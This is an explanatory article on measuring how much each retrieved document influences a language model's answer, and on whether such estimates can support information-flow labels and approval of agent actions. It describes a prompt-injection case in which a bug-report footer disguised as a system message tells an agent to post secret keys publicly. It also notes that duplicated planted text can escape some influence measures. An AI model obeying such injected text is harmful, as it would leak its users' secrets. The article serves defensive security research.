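# Estimating how much each context document influences a language model's output, and how far access decisions can rely on the estimate

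## Why would a system need to know which documents shaped an answer?

Influence estimation for language models means estimating how much each document in a model's prompt affected its output. Its methods of measurement come from machine learning, and its main use is in computer security. Many AI assistants answer from material they fetch as they work, such as company files, emails and web pages. Some of that material is secret, and some comes from strangers. If an operator knew that a secret memo had not influenced an answer, they could let more people read the answer. They could also let an invoice payment go through if they knew that a stranger's web page had not influenced the decision to pay. A separate line of research studies which training examples shaped the model itself.

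### How a model answers from documents

On its own, a language model can answer only from what it learned in training. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, adds a search step. A retriever picks the documents in a collection that are most relevant to the user's question and puts them into the prompt beside it, and the model generates its answer from the whole prompt. An agent, which is a model that can call tools such as web search or an email client, also gets outside text in its prompt. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop, in which the model requests a tool call, the surrounding software runs it and appends the result to the conversation, and the model receives the whole conversation again before its next step.

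Each separate piece of text that enters this way, such as a web page, an email or a tool result, is a context document. Together these documents make up the context, and the text or tool call the model produces is the completion. Terms vary between fields. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the same retrieved passage is called "evidence" in attribution research, "context" in RAG research and a "taint source" in security.

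Models produce a completion one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given everything that comes before. Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, write $x$ for the user's prompt, $C$ for the context and $y$ for the completion. In that notation the probability of a completion of $n$ tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Since products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, researchers usually take logarithms and add:

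$$\log p(y \mid x, C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x, C, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before the $i$-th. A completion of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. The nearer the log-probability is to zero, the more likely the completion. The context $C$ appears in every term, so any document in the prompt can in principle affect any token. The formula also works for contexts other than the one that produced $y$, so one can hold the completion fixed, change the documents, and measure how much the log-probability changes.

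### Labels, and why a system would attach them

Ordinary access control restricts who may open a file but not where the information goes afterward, as Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) observe in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security*, a survey of three decades of work on the problem. For example, an assistant with permission to read a salary file can repeat a salary to someone without that permission. Information-flow control tries to prevent this by labeling data and carrying the labels over to whatever software derives from it.

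A confidentiality label marks how secret a piece of data is, and an integrity label marks how trustworthy it is. Sabelfeld and Myers credit Kenneth Biba with the observation that the two mirror each other, since confidentiality means keeping information from the wrong destinations and integrity means keeping out information from the wrong sources.

The integrity side has become urgent for language models because of prompt injection, in which the model follows text in a context document as if it were an instruction from the user. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes a typical case, in which an agent sorts bug reports on a software project. An attacker files a report about a failed build and adds a footer, disguised as a system message, that tells the agent to open a file of passwords and keys and post its contents as a public comment. A human reader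 would notice the odd footer, but the model receives a single string of text whose syntax doesn't separate the bug report from the command. Developers train models to resist such commands, but this doesn't always work, and the attacker can keep trying.

Labels become useful once they have an order. By convention, labels that allow more uses sit lower, so public is below confidential, and trusted is below untrusted because untrusted data has more restrictions. Combining the two scales gives four labels, with (trusted, public) at the bottom and (untrusted, confidential) at the top. The other two, (trusted, confidential) and (untrusted, public), lie in between, and neither is above the other because each is stricter on one scale and looser on the other.

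Such an order is a lattice if any two labels have a lowest label at least as restrictive as both and a highest label at least as permissive as both. The first, called the join, matters here because it is the least restrictive label that covers all the inputs. The join of the two middle labels above is (untrusted, confidential). Confidentiality labels can also be lists of permitted readers, in which case the join is the overlap of the lists. If one document is open to Ann, Bob and Carol and another to Bob, Carol and Dan, only Bob and Carol may read something that draws on both.

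### Why passing on every label is safe

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) gave the standard rule that the result of any operation gets the join of its inputs' labels. Denning derived this from consistency. The result must be at least as restricted as each input because an operation can return an input unchanged, as addition does when the other number is zero. It need not be more restricted than that, because if both inputs may flow separately to some place, their combination may too. Permitted flows are transitive, so a sequence of steps is secure if each step is.

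The rule is attractive for language models because it requires no knowledge of the model. If a completion carries the join of the confidentiality labels in its context, anyone allowed to read the completion is also allowed to read every document behind it, so it doesn't matter whether the model quoted a secret, paraphrased it or revealed it through word choice. Similarly, if a completion counts as trusted only when every document in its context does, untrusted text cannot have influenced a trusted completion. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) take this approach in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, treating the model as a black box and assuming that any untrusted input could make it misbehave in any way.

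The guarantee depends on correct labels at the start. In the experimental security module that Microsoft ships for building agents, a data source that the developer forgot to label counts as trusted and public. Costa and colleagues prove that their version of the rule stops direct flows of secret data into places an outsider can see, but an outsider may still infer something by watching which tools the agent calls and in what order.

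### The travel-claims question

Suppose a manager asks a company assistant for the deadline for travel claims. The retriever returns three documents. The staff handbook states that claims are due within 30 days of the end of a trip. A page from an outside website offers general advice on business expenses. The third document is a confidential memo about a planned office closure, which mentions travel once but is irrelevant to the question. The manager has permission to read all three, so access control blocks none of them. The assistant answers, "30 days after the trip ends."

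| Document | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | trusted | public |
| Outside web page | untrusted | public |
| Office-closure memo | trusted | confidential |
| Join of all three | untrusted | confidential |

A strict system gives the answer the label in the last row, the top of the lattice. The manager may read it. Every word of the answer is in the handbook, but the manager may not forward it to a new employee who lacks clearance for the memo, and the assistant may not post it in a channel open to all staff. An agent also may not rely on it to submit a claim or send reminders on the manager's behalf, because the system treats the answer as possibly the work of whoever wrote the web page. If the retriever had returned only the handbook, the same words would carry the label (trusted, public) and none of these restrictions would apply.

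### Label creep

Each document added to the join either leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive, and no later step loosens it. This leads to label creep, in which results end up with labels too sensitive for their intended purpose. Sabelfeld and Myers give label creep as the reason why systems that compute labels as a program runs proved too restrictive for general use. *Sightline* (2026), a study of how data flows through applications built on language models, makes creep countable by defining it as the labels that the strict rule attaches from inputs that do not flow into the output. If the deadline came from the handbook alone, both "untrusted" and "confidential" are creep.

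Agents make the problem worse because their context keeps growing. Microsoft lists this as a limitation of its own module: once the text of one untrusted bug report enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops that text. Lists of permitted readers shrink just as quickly. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an agent answers a user's emails. One message is between Alex and Priya and another is between Alex and Marco, so only Alex may read a reply that draws on both. This correctly keeps the sales figures in Priya's message from Marco, but the rule would exclude him even if she had written about lunch. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

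In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used simulation to test whether a better arrangement of agents could avoid this without anyone having to lower a label. They generated more than 9,000 random tasks, each with 4 to 20 interdependent tool calls, and divided the calls among a group of agents. Some calls introduced a high-sensitivity label, and any agent exposed to the label kept it. They measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced the high label or ran under it.

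Densely connected groups of agents lost less (the correlation between density and loss was −0.96), because information could go straight to the agent that needed it without tainting an intermediary. With four sensitive calls in a task, a group that routed everything through one hub lost about five percentage points more than an ideal network with a direct link for every dependency. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents also reduced losses, as did splitting the work among more agents, though the number of links to monitor could then grow with the square of the number of agents. Losses remained even in the ideal network, and the paper concludes that such systems also need a safe way to lower labels. The simulations didn't use a language model, so the percentages are weak evidence about any real workload. The conclusion depends less on them, because nothing in the simulated systems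 ever lowers a label.

A compiler can examine every path through a conventional program and establish that a secret variable never reaches a given output. This is hard to do for a language model, which has no comparable program text to inspect and runs as one large computation in which every document can influence every token. Giving an output a less restrictive label therefore requires some other justification, and an estimate of influence is one candidate.

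### What a deployed assistant does

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office software, follows the strict rule for confidentiality. Each organisation gives its sensitivity labels priority numbers, usually with higher numbers for more sensitive content. According to Microsoft's documentation, the latest response in a Copilot chat displays the highest-priority label from the data used for that chat. New documents inherit a label in the same way. In an example from Microsoft's training material, a proposal that draws on a "Highly Confidential" financial analysis and a "Confidential" brief is labelled "Highly Confidential". Because the labels form a single ranking, the join is the higher of the two. Microsoft documents the same rule for Copilot Cowork, its agent for long jobs across several applications. Collab365's *Copilot-generated files now inherit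 sensitivity labels* (2026) reports that the July 2026 release extended the rule to files that Copilot generates.

The rule does not depend on how much a source contributed. Microsoft does not specify in this documentation whether a file that Copilot retrieved but did not use counts as "data used". If it does, the travel-claims answer would display the memo's label. The practice is also looser than the theory, because a user can replace an inherited label, or remove it where the organisation does not make labels mandatory. Microsoft also lists sources whose labels Copilot does not recognise, including Teams chats and data that arrives through plugins, so a label can be too low as well as too high. Sensitivity labels grade only secrecy, so they cannot be used to judge whether a source is trustworthy.

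### The two decisions at issue

One decision is whether to relabel an answer. The strict label on "30 days after the trip ends" is (untrusted, confidential), and the manager wants to send the answer to the whole team. Siddiqui and colleagues propose passing on only the labels of documents that influenced the answer, which here would be the handbook's label.

The other decision is whether to allow or block an agent's action. Suppose the manager had asked the assistant to find the deadline and then submit a claim, and the assistant now proposes the tool call that submits it. Costa and colleagues give two rules that a system can check before allowing the call. A call with serious consequences may proceed only if its label is trusted, and data may leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may read the data. With the web page and the memo in the context, the call fails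 the first rule, and it also fails the second if anyone in the claims office lacks clearance for the memo. An influence estimate might show that neither document influenced the call.

Without such an estimate, systems commonly ask a person to approve the blocked call. Microsoft's engineers argue that this scales poorly and makes reviewers less vigilant. A manager who has approved forty harmless calls in a morning is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

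## What does it mean to say that a document influenced an answer?

An influence estimate can inform an access decision only if it measures the kind of influence that matters for that decision. "Influence" can mean that the answer needed a document, that the document was enough to produce the answer, that it deserves a share of the credit, that small edits to it would change the answer, or only that it states the same thing as the answer. A document can score near zero on one of these measures and high on another.

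### Support

People who ask where an answer came from often want to know whether a source backs it up. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes this corroborative attribution, which looks for sources that support or imply a statement, from contributive attribution, which looks for the sources that caused the model to generate it. In the paper's example, a model misreads a fact, and nothing in the context supports the resulting statement. A corroborative method may therefore find no source, while a contributive method should find the misread passage.

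Suppose the staff handbook also gives employees 60 days to repay cash advances, and the assistant tells the manager that travel claims are due within 60 days. The handbook caused that answer but doesn't support it. Conversely, a copy of the handbook on an outside website supports "30 days" whether or not the model used the copy.

Knowing which documents support an answer helps a reader check it, but support is the wrong basis for access decisions. In Microsoft's bug-report example, the fake system message supports no claim but can still control what the agent does.

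### Necessity

The remaining notions concern cause. To define them, fix the completion $y$ that the model actually produced, and write $v(S)$ for its log-probability when the prompt contains only the documents in some set $S$:

$$v(S) = \log p(y \mid x, S)$$

A document is necessary to the extent that the completion becomes less likely without it. The leave-one-out score of document $d_i$ in context $C$ is

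$$\text{LOO}_i = v(C) - v(C \setminus \{d_i\})$$

With natural logarithms, a score of 0.01 means that the document makes the completion about 1% more likely, and a score of 2.94 means that the completion is about 19 times as likely with the document as without it. A document can also influence the model by making the completion less likely, which gives a negative score. If the web page states a deadline of 60 days, removing the page might raise the probability of "30 days after the trip ends" from 0.80 to 0.95, for a score of −0.17.

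The same formula works for part of an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the answer's earlier tokens unchanged and score only the selected words, so one can estimate what influenced the figure "30" separately from the sentence around it.

A cruder measure of necessity counts how often the model's decision changes. In *Necessary or Sufficient?*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) alter one part of the input, run the model three times, and record the share of runs in which the decision differs from the original. This requires no access to probabilities, but three runs could easily miss the influence of a document that lowers an answer's probability from 0.95 to 0.60, because that answer remains the most likely.

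### Sufficiency

A document is sufficient if the model would give the same answer from that document alone, which means that $v(\{d_i\})$ is close to $v(C)$. One also has to check $v(\varnothing)$, the log-probability with no documents. If the manager had asked for the capital of France, every document in the collection would count as sufficient, because the model can answer without any of them.

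Necessity and sufficiency often rank the same inputs differently. Pawar and colleagues measured both for eight models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on two tasks, matching a client to a financial advisor and rating how risky a prompt was. Each model named the three factors that mattered most to its decision, and the researchers ranked those factors by each measure. The correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task, depending on the model, and from 0.38 to 0.87 in the risk task. The factors were fields in a client profile or passages in a prompt, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the two measures would rank retrieved documents differently. But some disagreement is to be expected whenever inputs overlap or depend on each other.

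### Average contribution

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. To apply it here, imagine adding the documents to an empty prompt one at a time in a random order, and note how much $v$ changes when $d_i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders. For $n$ documents,

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{d_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{d_i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

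The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the documents in $S$ come before $d_i$. Ten documents have 1,024 subsets, so researchers usually estimate the average from a sample of those subsets.

*Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Nematov, Kalai and colleagues, 2025) lists the properties that make Shapley values attractive. The scores add up to the total effect of the documents, $v(C) - v(\varnothing)$. Documents that contribute equally get equal scores, and a document that never changes anything gets zero. When two games are added together, each document's score is the sum of its scores in the separate games. The paper suggests that log-probabilities generally violate these properties because documents interact. That seems to be a mistake, because the properties hold for any $v$. Interaction does mean that a document's Shapley value can be very different from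 the effect of removing that document.

### Documents that repeat or complete each other

Setting aside the confidential memo for now, suppose the web page also gives the 30-day deadline, perhaps because someone copied the handbook onto it. This is the redundant case, in which either document alone is enough to supply the deadline.

Alternatively, suppose the handbook says that claims are due within the travel agency's standard period, and the web page, which belongs to the agency, gives that period as 30 days after the trip. The model now needs both documents to answer. We call this the complementary case. Nematov and colleagues would call it synergy and use "complementary" for documents that each supply a separate part of the answer.

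The probabilities of "30 days after the trip ends" might then be as follows, with natural logarithms in brackets.

| Documents in the prompt | Redundant case | Complementary case |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook and web page | 0.95 (−0.051) | 0.95 (−0.051) |
| Handbook only | 0.94 (−0.062) | 0.05 (−2.996) |
| Web page only | 0.94 (−0.062) | 0.05 (−2.996) |
| Neither | 0.05 (−2.996) | 0.05 (−2.996) |

In the redundant case, each document has a leave-one-out score of −0.051 − (−0.062), or about 0.01. Removing both documents has an effect of 2.94, but the two scores add up to only 0.02 because when one document is removed, the other still supplies the information. In the complementary case, each document scores 2.94, and the scores add up to 5.89, twice the total effect.

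Two documents can be added in only two orders, so each document's Shapley value is the average of two contributions. In the redundant case, whichever document comes first adds 2.93 and the other adds 0.01, so each averages 1.47. In the complementary case, the first document adds nothing and the second adds 2.94, so each again averages 1.47.

So both documents get the same Shapley value in both cases, even though the cases differ in a way that matters for access. If a system drops the untrusted web page, the probability of getting the answer is still 0.94 in the redundant case but falls to 0.05 in the complementary case. Nematov and colleagues conclude from their own tests that one cannot tell duplicate documents from complementary ones by the scores alone.

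The subset probabilities contain the missing information. Subtracting $v$ for each document alone from $v$ with both documents, then adding $v$ with neither, gives −2.92 in the redundant case and +2.94 in the complementary case. A negative result means that the documents substitute for each other, and a positive one means that they depend on each other.

Leave-one-out is right about the web page in both cases only because the handbook is trusted. If a second web page replaces the handbook, both sources of the deadline are untrusted, and in the redundant case each page still scores 0.01. A system that tested the pages one at a time would find no influence from either and label the answer trusted, although the answer has a probability of only 0.05 without the two pages. To detect their combined influence, the system has to remove all the untrusted documents at once.

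Some researchers think repeated material should get a low score. Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, define a document's influence as the information it adds about the output once all the other documents are known (formally, conditional mutual information). In their example, someone asks three people the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats this, C says to turn right, and the person turns left. They argue that an explanation should credit A and give B almost nothing. But their own corollary gives exact duplicates a score of zero each, so if B's advice is an exact copy, A gets no credit either. This may be acceptable when the aim is to stop repetition from inflating a source's importance, but it is a serious problem for security, because an attacker who plants the same text twice would appear to have had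 no influence.

### Local sensitivity

Instead of removing a document, one can change it slightly. Local sensitivity is the distance between the model's output distributions before and after a small change to one document, with everything else held fixed:

$$\Delta\bigl(p(\cdot \mid x, C),\; p(\cdot \mid x, C')\bigr)$$

Here $C'$ is the context with the edited document, and $\Delta$ is any measure of distance between distributions. Gradient-based methods are the limiting case, in which the edit is infinitesimally small.

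A document can be essential to an answer even if small edits to the document don't change the answer. If someone rewrites "within 30 days" in the handbook as "no later than 30 days after", the answer should stay the same. But in the original example, only the handbook gives the deadline, so deleting the sentence would make the answer very unlikely. Pawar and colleagues saw this in the risk task. When they replaced a risky passage with another of the same kind, the model's rating changed in about a third of runs, whether the model had named that kind of risk first, second or third. When they replaced the passage for the risk named first with a contrasting one, the rating changed in 71% of runs.

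The result also depends on what counts as a small change. Changing "30" to "20" alters only one character in the handbook but would probably change the answer. Local sensitivity is useful for testing whether an answer is stable, but a low value is poor evidence that the model could have given the same answer without the document.

### A measure from privacy research

When the concern is leakage, a weakness of the leave-one-out score is that a document's effects on different tokens can cancel out. Suppose a completion has two tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 when a document is present and 0.4 and 0.8 when it is absent. The completion has probability 0.32 either way, so the leave-one-out score is zero, although the document changed each token's probability by a factor of two.

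Flemings, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Privacy Leakage of Augmented Contextual Knowledge in Language Models*, avoid this by taking the absolute difference at each token and adding up the differences. For a whole document, their "context influence" is

$$\tau_i = \sum_{t} \bigl|\log p(y_t \mid x, C, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, C \setminus \{d_i\}, y_{<t})\bigr|$$

In the two-token example, this gives 0.69 + 0.69, or about 1.39. The total is never smaller than the absolute value of the leave-one-out score, and it treats a document that made the answer less likely the same as one that made it more likely. This makes sense for secrets, since a reader can learn from an effect in either direction.

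The measure borrows from differential privacy, a standard for releasing results computed from personal data. The standard requires that, for every possible dataset, removing any one record changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, up or down. Flemings and colleagues calculate the change only for one context and the one response the model gave. They describe the result as a lower-bound estimate of the leakage, so a small value does not guarantee that little leaked.

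They also warn that lower influence doesn't necessarily mean better privacy. They compared two models of the same size, GPT-Neo and OPT, on questions about medical abstracts. Only GPT-Neo's training data included such abstracts. The context had less influence on GPT-Neo (38.8 against 45.7), presumably because its training had already covered some of the material. But GPT-Neo repeated the context slightly more often: 54 of its 1,000 responses took at least half of their tokens directly from the context, against 47 for OPT. The researchers argue that such repetition should be attributed partly to training, which is reasonable if the aim is to find the source of a leak, but a reader who isn't supposed to see the information learns it either way.

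### Noninterference

Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero requires that the records make no difference. Computer security has an older requirement of this kind, noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates it as a removal test. A system is secure if, for any sequence of actions, deleting those by users who are not supposed to affect a given observer leaves the outputs that observer sees unchanged. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of Security*, treats confidentiality (secrets must not affect public outputs) and integrity (untrusted inputs must not affect trusted outputs) as two instances of the requirement.

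The original definition assumes a deterministic machine, but language models usually choose their tokens at random. One could adapt it by requiring only that the set of possible outputs stay the same whatever the secret is. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe a system that meets this standard by outputting 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. But if it chooses each option with equal probability, it outputs 1 two thirds of the time when the bit is 1 and one third of the time when the bit is 0, so repeated observation reveals the bit. A language model could meet the standard, or nearly meet it, even if the secret strongly affected its output, because it gives almost every completion some small probability under any prompt.

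The probabilities themselves therefore have to match. Let $A$ be the documents that a label allows, and let $r$ and $r'$ be any two versions of the restricted text. Noninterference requires

$$p(y \mid x, A, r) = p(y \mid x, A, r') \quad \text{for all } x, A, r, r' \text{ and } y$$

An ordinary model with the restricted text in its prompt will not satisfy this condition. *AgentSecBench* (2026) notes that each output token depends on the whole prompt. Some version of the restricted text, such as a direct order to answer "banana", will almost certainly change the answer's probabilities.

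Software around the model can still satisfy the requirement by controlling what enters each prompt. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) designed a small programming language for agents in which every value and conversation carries a label. Their computer-checked proof shows that every program in the language satisfies a version of probabilistic noninterference. Restricted data can still affect whether a program finishes, but the resulting difference between two output distributions is at most the average chance of not finishing. The guarantee comes from tracking labels and doesn't require measuring influence.

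### Why one ablation is not enough

An ablation compares the actual restricted text with no text, for one question and one completion, while noninterference covers every version of the text and every question. Clarkson and Schneider show that requirements of this kind concern sets of runs, so a single run is not enough to judge them. For some forms of noninterference, two runs that differ where they should agree are enough to prove a violation, but two runs that agree are little evidence that the requirement holds.

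An answer can reveal something about a document even when the document's leave-one-out score is zero. Suppose the office-closure memo doesn't change the travel rules, so "30 days after the trip ends" has probability 0.95 with or without it, and the score is exactly zero. Suppose also that the probability of "30 days" would have been 0.10 if the memo had told staff at the closing office to submit claims within 14 days. An employee who knows that the assistant consults such memos learns something about this one by reading "30 days". If the employee had thought the two versions equally likely, the probability of the 14-day version falls to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95), or just under 10%.

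Conventional software has the same problem. Garby and colleagues found an example in CaMeL, a defence that tracks data through the code an agent writes. CaMeL raises a variable's label when the program assigns secret-dependent data to it. In their example, the program skips an assignment when an account balance is above a threshold, so the variable keeps its public label. But anyone who reads the variable can tell from its value that the balance is above the threshold.

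### Which notion each decision needs

To relabel an answer, a system must measure how the answer's probability changes when it removes all the restricted documents together, $v(C) - v(A)$. A small drop means that the restricted documents were unnecessary as a group and that the permitted documents, combined with the model's prior knowledge, are sufficient. Separate scores for each document cannot replace this measurement, as the two web pages showed, and Shapley values divide credit among documents, which the decision doesn't require. Even a change of exactly zero shows only that the permitted documents can account for the answer. Showing that readers learn nothing about the memo would require noninterference.

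Approving an agent's action also requires removing a group of documents together, in this case all the untrusted ones, with $y$ as the complete tool call, including the recipient and the amount. A single accurate ablation is stronger evidence about integrity than about secrecy, because the concern here is whether the text actually present changed what the agent did. If the same call is just as likely without a stranger's text, the stranger gained nothing from it on this occasion. The agent might have behaved differently with another web page, which matters for the safety of the system as a whole but less for this payment.

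Suppose the manager deliberately releases a secret by asking the assistant to send the closure memo to an outside lawyer who has no clearance for it. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a command shell for AI agents, discusses a policy that allows data to go to unauthorised readers as long as no adversary influenced the decision to send it. Under this policy, the system has to establish that the web page did not influence the decision to send the email or the choice of recipient. Measuring the memo's influence on the email would be pointless, because the email contains the memo.

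## How is influence measured by removing documents, and what does it cost?

A system that already has a list of the documents a label rules out can remove them all in a single ablation. Most published methods address the harder problem of scoring every document separately, or finding the few that mattered among many. The compute they need depends on how often they run the model and how long the prompt is each time.

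A run here usually means scoring the original completion under a prompt with documents removed, rather than generating a new one. Nematov and colleagues call this teacher forcing. Because the whole completion is already known, the model can score all of its tokens in a single pass through the network (a forward pass), whereas generating a completion takes one pass per token.

Prompt length can affect running time more than the number of runs does. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, split documents of about 11,000 words into 100-word passages and scored them with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Giving the model one passage at a time took 4.2 seconds per answer, while removing one passage at a time took 192 seconds. Both procedures need about the same number of runs, but removing one passage leaves nearly the whole document in every prompt.

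### Leave-one-out and exact Shapley values

Leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs for n documents, one with all the documents in the prompt and one for each document with that document removed. The travel-claims question takes 4 runs, ten documents take 11, and twenty take 21. If the system records token probabilities while it generates the answer, it can skip the first run.

The count grows quickly when the units are smaller than documents. Cohen-Wang and colleagues worked with sentences, and the encyclopedia articles in one of their datasets averaged 166 sentences, with a maximum of 872. Labels usually apply to whole documents, so a system that makes access decisions can avoid most of this extra computation.

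Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of the documents, so $n$ documents take $2^n$ runs. Ten documents take 1,024 runs and twenty take 1,048,576. At one run per second, that is 17 minutes for ten documents and 12 days for twenty. No assistant could do this before every reply, but researchers can do it for small experiments. Nematov and colleagues computed exact values for 100 questions per dataset with ten documents each, which took 102,400 runs per dataset for each model.

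### Sampled Shapley values and KernelSHAP

The standard shortcut averages over a few random orders of the documents instead of all of them. Adding n documents one at a time in a given order takes about n runs and gives one marginal contribution for each document. Averaging over twenty orders of twenty documents takes just under 400 runs. A variant called truncated Monte Carlo Shapley needs fewer runs because it stops partway through each order.

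KernelSHAP gets all the scores from a single regression. It scores a sample of subsets and fits a linear function that predicts each subset's score from which documents it contains. The fit gives a subset $S$ the weight

$$\pi(S) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

so that very small and very large subsets count most. With ten documents, a subset of one or nine has a weight of 0.1, seventy times the weight of a subset of five. If the regression uses every subset, the fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. With a sample they are approximations, and *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) warns that the approximation gets much worse when the sample is small. Its rule of thumb is ten runs per document, or all $2^n$ subsets if that is fewer. This comes to 100 runs for ten documents and 200 for twenty.

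### ContextCite

ContextCite, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced in 2024, also fits a linear function but assumes that only a few sources matter. Later methods commonly use it as a baseline. The algorithm is short:

1. Draw a random subset of the sources, keeping each one with probability 1/2.
2. Score the original completion with only that subset in the prompt, which gives a probability $p$.
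3. Convert $p$ to its logit, $g = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$.
4. Repeat until there are $m$ pairs of subsets and logits. The paper tests values of $m$ from 32 to 256.
5. Fit a sparse linear function to the pairs.
6. Use the fitted weights as the sources' influence scores.

A linear function can output any number, but a probability must lie between 0 and 1, so the logit converts probabilities to an unbounded scale. A probability of 0.05 becomes −2.94, 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.95 becomes 2.94. A long completion has a tiny total probability, so its logit is almost the same as its log-probability.

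For the fit, ContextCite uses the LASSO, a regression with a penalty on the size of the weights. Write $z_{ij} = 1$ if source $j$ is in the $i$-th subset and 0 if it isn't. The LASSO chooses an intercept $b$ and weights $w$ that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Bigl(g_i - b - \sum_{j} w_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j} |w_j|$$

The penalty pushes the weights of unimportant sources to exactly zero, so the method can work with fewer runs than sources. In the paper's main example, Llama 3 8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences, and 32 ablations are enough for a fit that closely predicts the effect of other ablations. Ordinary regression would need at least 99 measurements to determine 98 weights and an intercept. A known result about sparse regression says that the number of runs needs to grow only in proportion to $k \log n$, where $k$ is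 the number of sources that matter and $n$ is the total number of sources, so adding irrelevant documents requires few extra runs.

The evidence suggests that $k$ is usually small, but it may be larger where documents overlap. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a source as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability by a factor of two or more. Sources that repeat each other fail that test even when the answer depends on them.

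By one estimate, measuring influence by removing documents takes 32 times as much compute as generating the response. This is probably an overestimate for long answers, because each prompt with documents removed is about half the original length and scoring the answer takes one pass. The runs are independent, so a system with enough hardware can do them all at once. The same runs can also be used to score any sentence of the answer.

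#### What a linear function cannot represent

A linear function has one weight per document and no term for a pair, so it cannot represent "either document will do" or "both are needed". In the redundant case from the previous section, the handbook and the web page both state the deadline. The answer's logit is 2.94 with both documents, 2.75 with either one and −2.94 with neither. Ignoring the small effect of the penalty, a fit to all four subsets gives each document a weight of 2.94. The fitted function predicts that the answer's probability is 0.80 with one document missing, but it is 0.94.

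In the complementary case, where the model needs both documents, the two weights are again 2.94. With one document missing, the function predicts a probability of 0.19, but the true probability is 0.05. ContextCite therefore distinguishes these cases no better than Shapley values do. The sum of the weights, 5.89, matches the effect of removing both documents. With more than two documents, the sum may not match the joint effect, but one extra run measures that effect directly.

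Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected repeated information to cause problems, and they suggest leaving a few ablations out of the fit and checking whether the function predicts them. This takes a few more runs and would reveal the misfit in both examples.

Influence can also pass through the completion itself. In the paper's example, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." If you score only the second sentence and keep the first fixed, the source that gave the birth year may get no credit, because the model can work out the age from its own previous sentence. The same could happen when an agent writes "the form is at this address", copying the address from an untrusted page, and then calls a tool with it. Scoring the whole completion avoids the problem within one reply, but not when the copied address is in an earlier turn that is now part of the prompt.

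*Tokengeist* (2026) traces influence backward through an agent's conversation, from a message to the earlier messages that shaped it. With ContextCite as the scorer, each call takes 64 forward passes over the conversation, so the compute adds up when a trace has several steps. Scoring by attention weights takes one call.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) combined three techniques to approximate leave-one-out with less compute. They tested these mainly on Llama 3.1 70B, using about 1,000 questions from each of three datasets.

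The simplest way to reduce the computation is to reuse earlier results. In a standard language model, the internal values computed for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. When the system removes the seventh document, it can keep the stored values for the first six and recompute only what follows. Averaged over all document positions, this halves the arithmetic. The measured speedup was 1.6 times, and the scores stayed the same apart from rounding.

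Hierarchical search reduces the number of runs by scoring paragraphs before sentences. The system removes each paragraph in turn, keeps the few with the highest scores, and then tests single sentences in a context made up only of those paragraphs. With ten paragraphs of four sentences each, keeping two paragraphs takes 10 runs on the full context and 8 on the shorter one, instead of 40 on the full context. This method assumes that a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores. For Llama 70B, the correlation between the two was 0.97. But if two paragraphs state the same deadline, removing either one changes little, so the search may discard both.

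The largest reduction in compute comes from using a proxy model, a smaller model that scores the completion in place of the one that wrote it. Compute falls roughly with the number of parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs about a ninth as much as one with 70 billion. The proxy only has to respond to missing sentences in a similar way, even if it couldn't write the answer itself. On one dataset, scores from the 8-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter model, and scores from a 1-billion-parameter Llama correlated at 0.88. Proxies from another family, such as Mistral 7B for Llama 70B, did somewhat worse. A compromise is to use the proxy to select a shortlist and score only that with the large model. The 8-billion-parameter proxy's top ten sentences included 85% of those that the large model scored unusually high.

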